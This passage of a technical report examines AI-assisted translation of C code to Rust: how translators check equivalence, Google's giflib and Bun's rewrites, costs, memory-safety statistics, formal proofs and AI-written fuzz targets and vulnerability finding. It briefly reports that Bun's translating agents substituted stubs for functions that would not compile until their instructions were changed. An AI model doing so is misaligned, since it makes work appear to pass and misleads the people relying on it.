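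VERT's translation of the hexagonal function passed a check of this kind. VERT is a translator that uses a model checker for Rust called Kani. It first converts the C program into a second Rust program by fixed rules, so that Kani can compare two programs in the same language. The comparison code ran the translation with n fixed at 12, then let n vary between 0 and 1 in the copy of the C program. Hassnain found that Kani never reached the assertion with this set-up. The loop limit may be the reason, since the translation's loop runs 12 times when n is 12 and a bounded checker can abandon a run that exceeds its limit. An unreached assertion cannot fail, so VERT recorded a pass.

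Even if the check had reached the assertion and the set-up had given both programs the same n from that range, the translation would still have passed, because n² and n(2n − 1) are equal only when n is 0 or 1. VERT also had a fuzzing check, but the released command only replayed saved inputs, and just 2 of the 506 test programs came with any.

A *proof* of equivalence covers all inputs, with no limit on loops or running time. It requires a mathematical description of what each program does. Galois is building CLEAR to produce such proofs for C programs that run several tasks at once and their Rust translations. CLEAR relies on a formal description of LLVM, a lower-level code that compilers can produce from both languages. It aims to prove *refinement*, which means that the new program can do only what the old one was allowed to do. This suits C well because where the C standard allows any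 result, the Rust program can produce a safe one.

Proofs of this kind are still rare. Li and colleagues consider them largely impractical for programs in two different languages, which is why most translators rely on tests. Heimdall, an exception in Hassnain's survey, uses symbolic methods to verify translations of eBPF programs, which are small pieces of code that run inside the Linux kernel.

A proof also applies only to the code and conditions included in it. The Linux code that Runtime Verification rewrote had contained a known vulnerability, caused by a mismatch between the step that calculates how much memory to reserve and the step that fills it. The company kept both steps in the version it analysed. If it had instead supplied plenty of memory, the flaw could not have occurred, and proving its absence would not have shown that the two steps matched.

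### Eleven translators tested again

Hassnain surveyed 34 systems that translate C to Rust with language models and report a success rate from an automatic check. In 25 of them, the model revises its translation after seeing how the translation performs on test inputs. Only six of those 25, including ORBIT and Reboot, also report results on inputs the model had no chance to adapt to. Heimdall is the only one of the 34 whose developers tested the check itself by giving it translations they knew were wrong.

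Hassnain was able to run both the released C programs and their Rust translations for eleven translation systems. Hassnain's scripts ran both programs in each pair on the same inputs, such as extreme numbers, empty and very large files, and unusual combinations of command-line options, and compared all the outputs.

A mismatch counted only if the C program met three conditions on that input, which together were meant to exclude undefined behaviour:

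- It ran without errors under sanitizers for memory errors and undefined behaviour, with two different compilers.
- It gave the same result at three levels of compiler optimisation.
- It gave the same result whether the compiler treated text characters as signed or unsigned numbers, a choice that the C standard leaves open.

Hassnain also removed two defects by hand after finding undefined behaviour in the C. Mismatches with the same cause counted as one defect.

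All eleven systems had released defective translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations, which were about one in eight of those tested. Of these defects, 93 were wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. In one, `tail -c 3` prints the last three lines of a file instead of the last three bytes. Another 54 defects appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In 12 cases, the Rust followed a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead of the C program. The last defect involved an unusual operation on a negative number.

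| System | Its own check | Translations tested | Defective | Defective but accepted by its own check | Planted bugs that Hassnain's tests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | Fuzzing, bounded model checking | 305 | 48 | 48 | At least 78% (integers), 60% (arrays) |
| FLOURINE | Differential fuzzing | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| ACTOR | Hidden tests | 149 | 36 | 26 | At least 42% |
| AdaTrans | Example tests, fuzzing | 100 | 9 | 1 | At least 75% |
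| RustMap | Functional tests | 94 | 14 | 1 | – |
| SACTOR | Whole-program tests | 34 | 5 | 5 | At most 63% |
| His2Trans | Project tests | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | Existing tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| RustAssure | Symbolic execution | 4 | 1 | No record | – |
| Syzygy | Differential tests | 1 | 1 | No record | – |
| PtrTrans | Differential tests | 1 | 1 | No record | 91% |

The systems' own checks accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations, and 56 of those 86 contained an outright error. For 81 of the 86, the check never compared the two programs on an input that reveals the defect. The choice of method mattered less than how the developers applied it. VERT used one of the strongest methods but accepted all 48 of its defective translations, while FLOURINE's fuzzer rejected all six of FLOURINE's.

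In 14 of ACTOR's 26 accepted defects, the translation differs from the C only in how it reads numbers, as with the program that refuses "3.14". These defects matter to someone whose scripts depend on the old behaviour, but they are much less serious than a compression program whose output nobody can open.

The last column of the table shows how many mistakes Hassnain's own tests could find. To measure this, Hassnain took Rust code that agreed with the C and planted one small bug at a time, such as replacing a plus with a minus or changing a constant by one. The tests caught 91% of these bugs in PtrTrans's code but only 20% in C2SaferRust's, mainly because many of the bugs were in code that the test inputs never ran. The count of 160 defects is therefore probably too low.

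The exact total could also be too high or too low for other reasons. An AI assistant sorted the mismatches into defects, and a human author independently labelled only 12 of them. The two agreed on the cause of all nine defects in that sample but disagreed twice about whether a case should count. Hassnain also added some exclusion rules after seeing the cases they affected, although these rules removed only three candidates. Several of the eleven systems date from 2024 or 2025, so their error rates may not apply to translators that use current models. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the weaknesses in the checks would remain, because a test that ignores half the output will still miss any mistakes in that half.

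### A second agent that looks for mismatches

Li and colleagues built a translation system, ACToR (unrelated to the ACTOR in the table), that uses two AI agents, a translator and a *discriminator*. During translation, the discriminator searches for inputs on which the Rust and C programs behave differently.

The translator starts with 15 tests written by people and produces safe Rust that passes them. The discriminator then reads the C program and the Rust translation and writes three new tests. Each must run properly on the C program, and at least one must produce a different result in Rust. A script lets the discriminator try many variations automatically. The new tests are added to the collection for good, and the translator revises its code until it passes all of them or runs out of attempts. After ten rounds there are 45 tests.

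Li and colleagues first tried this on six small command-line programs, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote at least 60 separate tests for each program to check the translations. Translations made with only the original 15 tests passed 89.2% of these separate tests on average, and ACToR's passed 98.2%. Ten more rounds added only 1.4 percentage points and roughly doubled the cost.

They also compared ACToR with a version whose second agent tried to write tests that run as many lines of the C program as possible. On 57 BSD utilities (standard command-line tools such as `ls` and `cp`), ACToR's translations passed 96.4% of the alternative's tests, while the alternative's translations passed 71.3% of ACToR's. ACToR cost $1,634 for all 57 programs, twice as much as the alternative, and took about two and a half hours per program.

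The extra money doesn't explain the difference. When Li and colleagues gave the alternative a similar budget on the six small programs, its translations passed 61.8% of ACToR's tests, while ACToR's translations passed 95.9% of the alternative's tests. Yet the alternative's tests ran more of the C code. Tests can run all of the code and still miss an error. The C version of the hexagonal function, for example, has a single line of calculation, so one test with n = 1 runs all of it, and the wrong translation passes.

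The mismatches are useful evidence because a developer can confirm each one by running both programs. Failing to find more is weaker evidence because it depends on how good the discriminator is. The 57 utilities had no tests written by people, so the 96.4% measures how ACToR did on tests written by another AI agent. Li and colleagues also restricted the experiment to programs that do one thing at a time and give the same output on every run. Servers and operating systems, which attackers often target, rarely meet these conditions.

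### Tests written by an AI model

Many C libraries lack tests that a translator can use. C has no standard testing framework, and existing tests may be incomplete or hard to run on Rust code. Arvinte and Cornelius, who developed Intel's IDEAS translator, therefore had Claude Mythos Preview write equivalence tests from the C code alone, separately from any translation.

The model worked on one library at a time in an isolated environment, where it could read and edit files and run commands. Its goal was 100% *branch coverage*, meaning that the tests take every possible route at every decision in the code. It could call only the library's public functions and had to avoid undefined behaviour, which separate tools checked for.

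The model wrote tests for 68 libraries from DARPA's Battery 02, each with no more than 3,500 lines. Branch coverage averaged 88%, with a median of 91%. Arvinte and Cornelius confirmed that the public functions of the two libraries with the lowest coverage could not reach any more of the code. The average cost per library was $13.20, and the median was $4.20. The model typically wrote two batches of tests before it stopped.

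IDEAS did as well with these AI-written tests as with the experts' tests. They cost a few dollars per library, so a lack of existing tests is now a weak reason to leave a small C library untested. Coverage measures test quality only indirectly, though, as the comparison with ACToR indicates. Planting bugs in correct translations, as Hassnain did, would better show how many mistakes the tests catch. The final check also needs tests that the translator has not used for feedback.

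### Google's replacement of giflib

Google has used a translation of this kind in its own production systems. The original program was giflib, a widely used C library of about 3,000 lines for handling GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes the project as an AI-assisted rewrite to reduce the risk from memory-safety vulnerabilities. Jonkers (2026), in *Trifecta Tech Foundation welcomes Google as Gold Sponsor*, calls it a step towards finding out whether such rewrites are feasible. 何 (2026) explains the procedure in a Taiwanese news report, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*.

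Two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, asked Gemini to translate the C code into Rust. They kept the names and definitions through which other programs call the library, so existing C code could use the new version. Humans had to correct Gemini's first attempt, which had problems with who owns the data behind a pointer and how long that data remains valid, especially in the foreign function interface.

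Gemini then improved the code in several rounds, while differential testing compared it with the original. Both versions decoded more than 30 million real GIF files, and the engineers required the resulting images to match bit for bit. This was a good test of whether ordinary users would notice any change. The engineers also ran a fuzzer for six days and 200 million iterations. It could add malformed files like those an attacker might send.

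The fuzzing revealed two flaws in the original C code. One was an edge-case error in the code for LZW, the compression method GIF files use. The other was a write past the end of a block of memory, which an earlier patch had introduced. Differential testing can find flaws like these because a mismatch may come from a mistake in either program.

Outside researchers later reported the second flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26740* (2026), the flaw's entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a publication date of 18 March 2026 and a severity of 8.2 out of 10. The faulty function replaces a block of image settings without checking that the new one fits, which could let a remote attacker crash a program. Google had already switched its production systems to the Rust version, so the flaw did not affect them.

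何 reports that the Rust version runs about as fast as the C. Google was confident enough in it to remove the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding, which shortened the longest delays. Without the sandboxes, a memory error in the foreign function interface would no longer be contained, so the remaining unsafe code matters more. Gemini also needed the most correction on this interface. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) likewise concludes that AI translations still need human oversight.

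Giflib was well suited to this kind of checking because it is small, its output is easy to compare exactly, and Google had millions of real files to test it on. A network server or a device driver may have none of these advantages.

The new library also protects only the systems that use it. Google has released it as open source under the name giflib-rs, but other users of the C version still need a patch. Debian's *CVE-2026-26740* lists three Debian releases as vulnerable and the corrected C library as available only in the versions still under development.

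## What replacing C code costs and how much risk it removes

### The price of a line

Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. At that price, rewriting the 112,000 lines of C in the Git program that Intel translated with IDEAS would cost $112 million. The IDEAS translation cost about 55 cents for each of the program's 4,600 or so symbols, which comes to roughly $2,500, or about 2 cents a line.

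The lower figure covers only the model's work in producing Rust that compiles, not tests, repair, review or deployment. AI-written tests for a small library typically cost a few dollars, but a developer spent about eight hours repairing this program, and that still did not show that all of it was correct.

Review probably costs much more than translation. A developer who costs $100 an hour and checks 200 lines an hour would need 580 hours to read the 116,000 lines of Rust. That would cost $58,000, more than 20 times as much as the translation. These rates are only illustrative, but even a reader five times as fast would cost more than the model did. The owner then has to deploy the new program, monitor it for faults and perhaps teach the maintainers Rust.

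The $1,000 estimate may also be too high for ordinary software. Anthropic's guide to large code migrations (2026) puts the conventional cost of moving a million lines to another language at $3 million to $4 million, or $3 to $4 a line. Wallach does not break down the $1,000 estimate. Software for aircraft or weapons could well cost far more per line than a commercial product because it has to pass expensive certification.

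### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

The price reported for a larger project covers more of the work. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate the Zig code into Rust, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so this account comes from an interested party.

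Bun's developers already ran their tests with a sanitizer and fuzzed the program around the clock, but they kept having to fix use-after-free and similar errors. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files. Two other copies reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong.

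None of the code worked at first. At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents began putting stubs in place of functions that would not compile, as IDEAS had done with parts of Git. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. When the agents first ran the full test suite on Bun's servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number had fallen to 23.

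Sumner merged the Rust code after 11 days, once it passed every test on Linux, macOS and Windows. The Linux run had 60,624 tests containing about 1.4 million checks, and Sumner did not skip or delete any.

The model use for rewriting Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust would have cost a customer about $165,000, or about 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks the work would have taken three engineers a year by hand. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts a year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier US company at about $165,000. Three such salaries come to $495,000, or 92 cents a line.

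| Estimate | Lines | Cost | Cost per line | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate cited by Wallach | 1 billion | $1 trillion | $1,000 | Rewriting old software |
| Conventional migration, according to Anthropic | 1 million | $3–4 million | $3–4 | Engineering work over four years |
| Bun by hand | 535,496 | About $495,000 | 92 cents | Three engineers' base salaries for a year |
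| Bun with Claude | 535,496 | About $165,000 | 31 cents | Model use, including AI review and repair |
| Git program with IDEAS | About 112,000 | About $2,500 | 2 cents | Translation into Rust that compiles |

By this estimate, AI cut Bun's cost to about a third and the time from a year to 11 days. The time saved probably mattered more, because Sumner would not have accepted a year in which the team could not fix bugs or security flaws. He says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory errors one by one. The $165,000 excludes Sumner's own time and the work after the merge, which included 11 rounds of AI security review.

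By July, users and developers had found 19 *regressions*, faults that the new version introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one, simplified:

```zig
// Zig: the call inside runs in every build
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == index);
```

```rust
// Rust: release builds skip the whole line
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == index);
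```

The line uses a `debug_assert!` to add a file to a list and check the result. Rust removes `debug_assert!` calls from the version that goes to users, so the file was never added there, although developers' own test builds worked correctly.

Another regression shows the benefit of Rust's checks. The translators had left a placeholder of 64 in the code that stores file names, where the original used 2,048. This reduced the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit. When they did, a mistake carried over from the Zig code made the program try to write just past the end of an array. Rust's check stopped the program. Bun's earlier Linux and macOS builds had no such check, so the same mistake would have overwritten other memory.

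Against these regressions, Bun's developers counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. A test that builds the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 megabytes of memory before the change and 609 after.

### Objections to the Bun rewrite

About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, similar to Android's share. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 of these blocks. It estimated that developers could replace about 9,300 with safe code and that about 4,000 would have to stay, many because Bun uses C and C++ libraries.

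A more serious criticism concerned code outside those blocks. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a report, published within days of the merge, that the function `PathString::init` discarded the information Rust uses to track how long a piece of text stays in memory. Code without the word `unsafe` could then refer to the text after the program had freed it. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe. Bun's audit likewise made correcting wrongly labelled functions its first step. Such functions undermine the main advantage of unsafe blocks, which is that reviewers know where to look.

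AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) raises a different objection, that Bun's developers could have reorganised the Zig code and made its rules about memory clearer. Nobody knows whether that would have been cheaper. Sumner had considered this approach, but thought home-made safeguards would be awkward to use and lack Rust's guarantees.

It is also unclear how many projects could repeat the result. Gergely thinks a team would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a large budget for model use. Bun's tests were unusually convenient because the developers had written them in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. Wallach notes that old programs often lack sophisticated tests.

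Anthropic's guide says a team needs a reliable way to judge the new program before translating the old one. It recommends checking the tests by running them on the original, which should pass, and on a deliberately broken version, which should fail, the same idea as Hassnain's planted bugs. A team without such tests would also have to pay for them, so 31 cents a line is probably too low an estimate for a C program of Bun's size with poor tests.

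### What Android's figures measure

Android has the best figures on how much Rust reduces memory errors. In about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability, an overflow in CrabbyAVIF that the team fixed before release. That is 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code.

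The Rust rate is uncertain because it is based on one flaw. If such flaws turn up at random, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number extends to 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. Even then, the C and C++ rate would be about 900 times higher. A bigger problem is that researchers have had many more years to find flaws in Android's C and C++ than in its Rust. The true difference may therefore be smaller, but the Rust code would need to contain a very large number of undiscovered flaws to eliminate it.

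The figures also describe Rust that Android's developers mostly wrote from scratch. Google's strategy is to use Rust for new code, and Vander Stoep's analysis concentrates on new and actively developed code. Developers writing from scratch could design their code around Rust's ownership rules, whereas a translator starts with a design meant for C and may keep raw pointers wherever that design does not fit the rules. Large AI translations are too recent to have a comparable record.

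A rough calculation can still show what a translation might achieve. Assume that a line of unsafe Rust is as likely to contain a memory error as a line of C, and that safe Rust contains none. Vander Stoep considers the first assumption much too pessimistic for Android, though it may suit translated code better. If *m* is the share of a program's vulnerabilities that are memory errors, and *u* is the share of the translation that is unsafe, then:

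share of all vulnerabilities removed = *m* × (1 − *u*)

If half of a program's vulnerabilities are memory errors, a translation with 4% unsafe code removes 0.5 × 0.96, or 48%, of its vulnerabilities. With 62% unsafe code, roughly what ENCRUST left, the figure falls to 19%. For a program like today's Android, where memory errors are at most a fifth of the vulnerabilities, even a translation with 4% unsafe code removes at most about 19%.

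The formula leaves out any new vulnerabilities that the translation introduces. It also counts a memory error as gone if it now only crashes the program. That is an improvement for most users but may not be enough for the owner of a server that must stay running.

### Whether old code needs replacing

Android's experience is also an argument for leaving old code alone. A 2024 Google analysis, as described by the security company ThreatDown, found that vulnerabilities decay exponentially as code ages, and that the vast majority are in new or recently changed code. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities declined even though the amount of memory-unsafe code grew. Google concluded that making new code memory-safe gives the best return.

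Exponential decay means that about the same fraction of the remaining flaws disappears each year. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws and developers find and fix half of those remaining every three years. About 500 are left after three years, 250 after six and 20 after 17. Rewriting the program then would cost as much as when it was new but would remove only 20 flaws, and the translation might introduce more than that.

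The decay curve is a strong reason to stop writing new C before replacing old C, but a weaker reason to leave the old code in place for good. The FreeBSD flaw that Claude found had survived for more than 17 years. The curve predicts that a few flaws will last that long, and an attacker may need only one.

The curve includes only flaws that somebody has found, so it also depends on how people search. A flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers both tend to miss may stay hidden indefinitely. A new search method can uncover many such flaws at once, so old code can become more dangerous without anyone changing it.

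Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that an unreleased model found critical vulnerabilities in major browsers and operating systems, which are among the most heavily examined software in the world. Claude has also found long-standing bugs in libraries from OSS-Fuzz. These discoveries show that years of testing are weaker evidence of safety than they seemed before AI systems began searching for bugs, although they do not show that old code has as many flaws per line as new code.

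An owner can also replace only the most exposed parts of a program. Wallach recommends starting with *parsers*, the code that reads files and messages and turns them into data the program can use. Parsers handle whatever an attacker sends, and Wallach says hand-written ones are arguably the source of 80% of CVEs in C and C++ programs. One example is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. OpenSSL did not check the length stated in an incoming message, which let attackers read private data from memory.

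Chromium has already replaced its parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON data with Rust versions, and Google has done the same with giflib. At Bun's rate of 31 cents a line, using a model to translate a 3,000-line library would cost less than $1,000. Parsers also suit differential testing, as giflib did. However, a parser in safe Rust can still interpret a message incorrectly and pass wrong data to the rest of the program.

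### Speed and readability

Translated programs can be slower than the originals. *Where Does the Performance Go?* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight C projects with their C2Rust translations by timing 19 tasks, such as compressing a file. The Rust version was more than 3% slower on 12 tasks, including eight on which it was more than 25% slower. The largest slowdown was 62.2%.

Some of the slowdown came from extra work, such as checking that array positions are valid, and some came from compiler optimisations that had worked on the C code but no longer applied. Yuan and colleagues identified nine recurring causes and turned them into rules for a language model. Their system, PERFR, finds the slowest functions, has the model rewrite them using the rules, and keeps a change only if the output stays the same and the program runs faster.

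In tests on 41 tasks from 12 other projects, PERFR made 40 faster than the C2Rust version and 18 faster than the original C. OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent, changed the program's output on four of the 41 tasks. Much of the lost speed can therefore be recovered, but someone has to check another round of AI changes.

Most of Reboot's interpreters became slower too, but giflib kept its speed and Bun became 2% to 5% faster. A slowdown of a few percent hardly matters in a tool that someone runs once a day, but a server's owner may have to buy more machines to make up for it.

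Maintainers also have to be able to read the translation. Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues (2026), in *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust*, studied seven standard command-line programs. They compared the output of C2Rust and two AI-based translators, C2SaferRust and TranslationGym, with versions that experienced Rust developers had written by hand. The lengths alone differ greatly:

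| Program | C2Rust | C2SaferRust | TranslationGym | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pwd` | 5,859 lines | 5,733 | 1,879 | 163 |
| `cat` | 7,460 | 7,280 | 2,575 | 890 |
| `tail` | 14,423 | 13,484 | 6,954 | 3,308 |

The `pwd` program does little more than print the name of the current folder. Boilerplate explains part of the length of C2Rust's version, but a maintainer still has to deal with 36 times as much code.

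Tadesse and colleagues used a standard Rust checking tool and GPT-4o to look for 18 kinds of problem, then examined a sample of the warnings by hand. None of the translators matched the human developers in every respect. TranslationGym produced less unsafe code but often introduced problems, such as operations that could stop the program unexpectedly. The human versions also had faults, mainly in readability and style.

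The comparison counts warnings per thousand lines, which favours long programs. C2Rust's `pwd` is 36 times as long as the human version, so at the same rate it would have 36 times as many warnings. Newer models probably write better Rust than these translators did, but a team also has to decide what kind of Rust it wants. Sumner asked for Rust that closely followed the Zig code so that Bun's developers would recognise it, and planned to make it more natural later.

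### Memory errors that remain in Rust

Rust programs can still contain memory errors, most likely in code that interacts with C libraries. In one example from the rewrite (Bun, 2026), the Rust code called a C library to close a communication channel and then freed the channel's memory. The library does not finish closing a channel immediately, so it would have used the memory after Rust had freed it, and then freed it again. The code compiled without errors, but an AI reviewer caught the mistake before the merge.

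Rust's standard library, which almost every Rust program uses, also contains unsafe code. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found several memory errors there with an AI scanning system. A program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them. The library's developers had wrongly assumed that a piece of code would not stop partway through, that code supplied by the library's users was correct, or that the underlying system behaved as expected.

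The compiler can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes tests of ways to use language models to find violations of a program's own rules. In one, researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is safe and looked at where the proof failed. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this produced dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program in safe Rust that reads memory after freeing it. The compiler had accepted such programs for more than seven years.

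These discoveries make little difference to the case for translation. An attacker usually controls a program's input, not its source code, so a compiler flaw is useful only if the program already contains the unusual pattern that triggers it. Developers can also fix the library or compiler once, which benefits every program they rebuild with the new version, whereas a C program can have a separate mistake at each place it handles memory.

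### Keeping the C code and proving it safe

Owners can also make C code safer without replacing it. Wallach mentions memory tagging, which recent Apple devices support. The processor labels each block of memory and each pointer with a small number, and stops the program if it uses a pointer to write to a block with a different number. This protects old software on new devices, but not on the many older computers still in use.

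A stronger option is to prove that an existing program has no memory errors. This used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines, an average of almost 1.5 million per library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

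Nobody could review that much text, but an ordinary program checks every step of each proof, so people need to examine only what the proof claims. Claude sometimes found a bug that made the claim false, and had to fix the bug before completing the proof.

The proofs support only narrow claims about a library's safety. A typical claim is that a test program built from the library, running one task at a time on a particular type of processor, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The proof does not cover applications that use other functions of the library or accept larger inputs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing how to model the program and what to prove about it.

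Within its limits, a proof has clear advantages over translation. The C code keeps its speed and, apart from any bug fixes, its familiar behaviour, and its maintainers do not need to learn Rust. Because Claude worked on the compiled code, the proof also does not depend on the C compiler being correct.

When a developer edits a C library, the old proof no longer applies, and someone has to produce a new one. If the library is translated to Rust instead, the compiler repeats its memory-safety checks at every build. Proof therefore seems better suited to a library that rarely changes, and translation to code that people will keep developing.

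## How AI finds vulnerabilities, by fuzzing and by reading code

While owners translate their C code or prove it safe, defenders still have to find flaws in the programs people are running now. Language models help by writing fuzz targets and by reading source code to look for mistakes.

### Fuzz targets written by a model

A fuzzer tests only the code that some fuzz target calls. Suppose Wallach's password checker were part of a larger program, as a function called `check_password`. A fuzz target for it could look like this:

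```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  char *text = malloc(size + 1);   // room for the input and an end marker
  memcpy(text, data, size);        // copy the fuzzer's bytes
  text[size] = 0;                  // add the end marker
  check_password(text);            // run the code under test
  free(text);
  return 0;
}
```

If the same program also reads a settings file, this target never tests the code that does so, however long the fuzzer runs. Someone has to learn how to call that code correctly and then write another target for it.

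Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) explains how OSS-Fuzz gave this job to a language model. The procedure copies what a developer would do:

1. Ordinary software collects the source code of the function under test, the code that calls it and the project's existing tests. The model uses all this to draft a fuzz target.
2. A compiler tries to build the target. If it fails, the model receives the error messages and corrects the code.
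3. The fuzzer runs the target for a short time. An immediate crash usually means that the target is wrong. One target for the database program SQLite tried to open data in a table that did not exist, so the model added a step to create the table.
4. The fuzzer runs the corrected target for much longer. For each crash, the model reads the crash report and the code, and decides whether the fault lies in the target or in the project.
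5. Someone fixes the vulnerability. Google wanted to automate this step too, but had nothing to show for it by November 2024.

The fourth step matters because a faulty target can make a sound program crash. If the target above did not add the end marker, `check_password` would read past the end of the text, and the sanitizer would report a memory error. A target for the compression library Snappy caused a crash by freeing memory that the library still needed, and the model correctly traced the crash to the target.

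Google's first version, in August 2023, covered only the first two steps. Google (2024) reported the following January that AI had let fuzzing reach up to 29% more lines of code in 160 projects. The new targets had found two vulnerabilities, in the libraries cJSON and libplist.

By November 2024, when the model could do the first four steps, its targets had reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 C and C++ projects, an average of about 1,400 lines per project. In one project, the tested code grew from 77 lines to 5,434. The new targets exposed 26 vulnerabilities that fuzzers had missed in hundreds of thousands of hours on these projects. By comparison, OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix at least 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years.

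One of the 26, CVE-2024-9143, was in OpenSSL, the encryption library that once contained Heartbleed. The flaw had probably been there for two decades, and Google believes none of the existing human-written targets could have found it. OSS-Fuzz reported it on 16 September 2024, and a fix came out a month later.

Another AI-written fuzz target found a flaw in a cJSON function that a human-written target already tested. A line of code may fail only under an option that the existing target never turns on, so a new target can be worth writing even for code that fuzzers already reach.

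Other groups have since taken up the method. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes a project that moved from auditing existing OSS-Fuzz targets to generating new ones, mainly for security-critical software with little fuzzing. It trusts a crash only if the target passes four checks on its source code:

- The target has no bugs of its own.
- It calls the library's functions in the order the library expects.
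- It enters through the library's public functions, so that a crash could also happen in real use.
- The function it starts from does something an attacker could plausibly exploit.

Models can also help a fuzzer by supplying better inputs. Team Atlanta, which won a DARPA competition for systems that find and fix flaws, concluded that running its Java fuzzer on more computers would not be enough. The team's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that the hard vulnerabilities needed structured, meaningful inputs that random changes could not produce. Its system, Gondar, therefore combines the fuzzer with AI agents.

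### From a past fix to a reproducible crash

Google's Big Sleep agent looks for vulnerabilities by reading code. It began as Project Naptime, an experiment at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, and became Big Sleep when the AI laboratory Google DeepMind joined. *Project Naptime* (Glazunov and Brand, 2024) explored whether a language model could follow the systematic approach of a human security researcher.

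The agent has tools similar to those a human researcher would use. A code browser looks up the source code of any function. A debugger runs the program on an input the agent wrote, can stop at a chosen line, and shows whether the program crashed. The agent can use these tools to form a theory about a flaw, test it and try again.

Google Project Zero usually gave the early agent a starting point, such as the details of a flaw that developers had already fixed. Programmers often repeat a mistake, and attackers were exploiting *variants*, which are flaws similar to ones with published fixes. Checking whether a particular mistake occurs elsewhere is a much narrower task than looking for anything wrong with a program.

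In 2024 the team tried this on SQLite, using an agent that ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team collected recent code changes and removed the trivial ones. For each remaining change, it gave the agent the altered lines and the developers' description, and asked it to look for related problems in the current version.

One of these runs found a serious flaw in SQLite. One of SQLite's data fields normally contains a column number, counted from zero, but the value −1 has a special meaning. One function did not handle that value, so it could write to memory before the start of an array.

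The agent found this mistake indirectly. It started from a large change to the way SQLite plans queries and suspected two other functions. Its first test failed because the agent's copy of SQLite lacked an extension the test needed. The agent searched the source code for a built-in alternative and wrote a new test. When the program crashed, the cause was only loosely related to the original change. The agent's theory had been vague until then, but after the crash the agent explained the cause clearly and accurately.

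The crash was easy to detect because the team had switched on SQLite's *assertions*, internal checks that stop the program when a condition that should always be true is false. The version for ordinary users omits these checks and would instead have written to the wrong memory. Anyone could confirm the finding by running the agent's input. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw reached an official release.

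Fuzzers had missed the flaw because the OSS-Fuzz target left out the extension containing the faulty function, and another target contained an older version without the mistake. Project Zero then ran AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer, with a suitable target and example inputs that included the relevant keywords, but it did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code, but in this case reaching new code was a poor indicator of progress towards the flaw. AFL is also poorly suited to SQL, because most random changes to a database query make it invalid.

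Claude has used a past fix in a similar way. VentureBeat reports that fuzzing and manual analysis had found nothing in Ghostscript, a program for processing PDF and PostScript files. Claude then searched the project's history and found a patch that added a size check before a call to a function. Another call to the same function, in a different file, still had no check.

Big Sleep's best-known discovery started from clues about a planned attack. In July 2025 Google announced that the agent had found CVE-2025-6965, a critical flaw in SQLite that attackers were preparing to use. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, wrote that Google had been able to "predict" the attack and cut it off. In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a spokesperson explained that Google's threat analysts had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not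 tell which flaw it used. They passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to locate the flaw.

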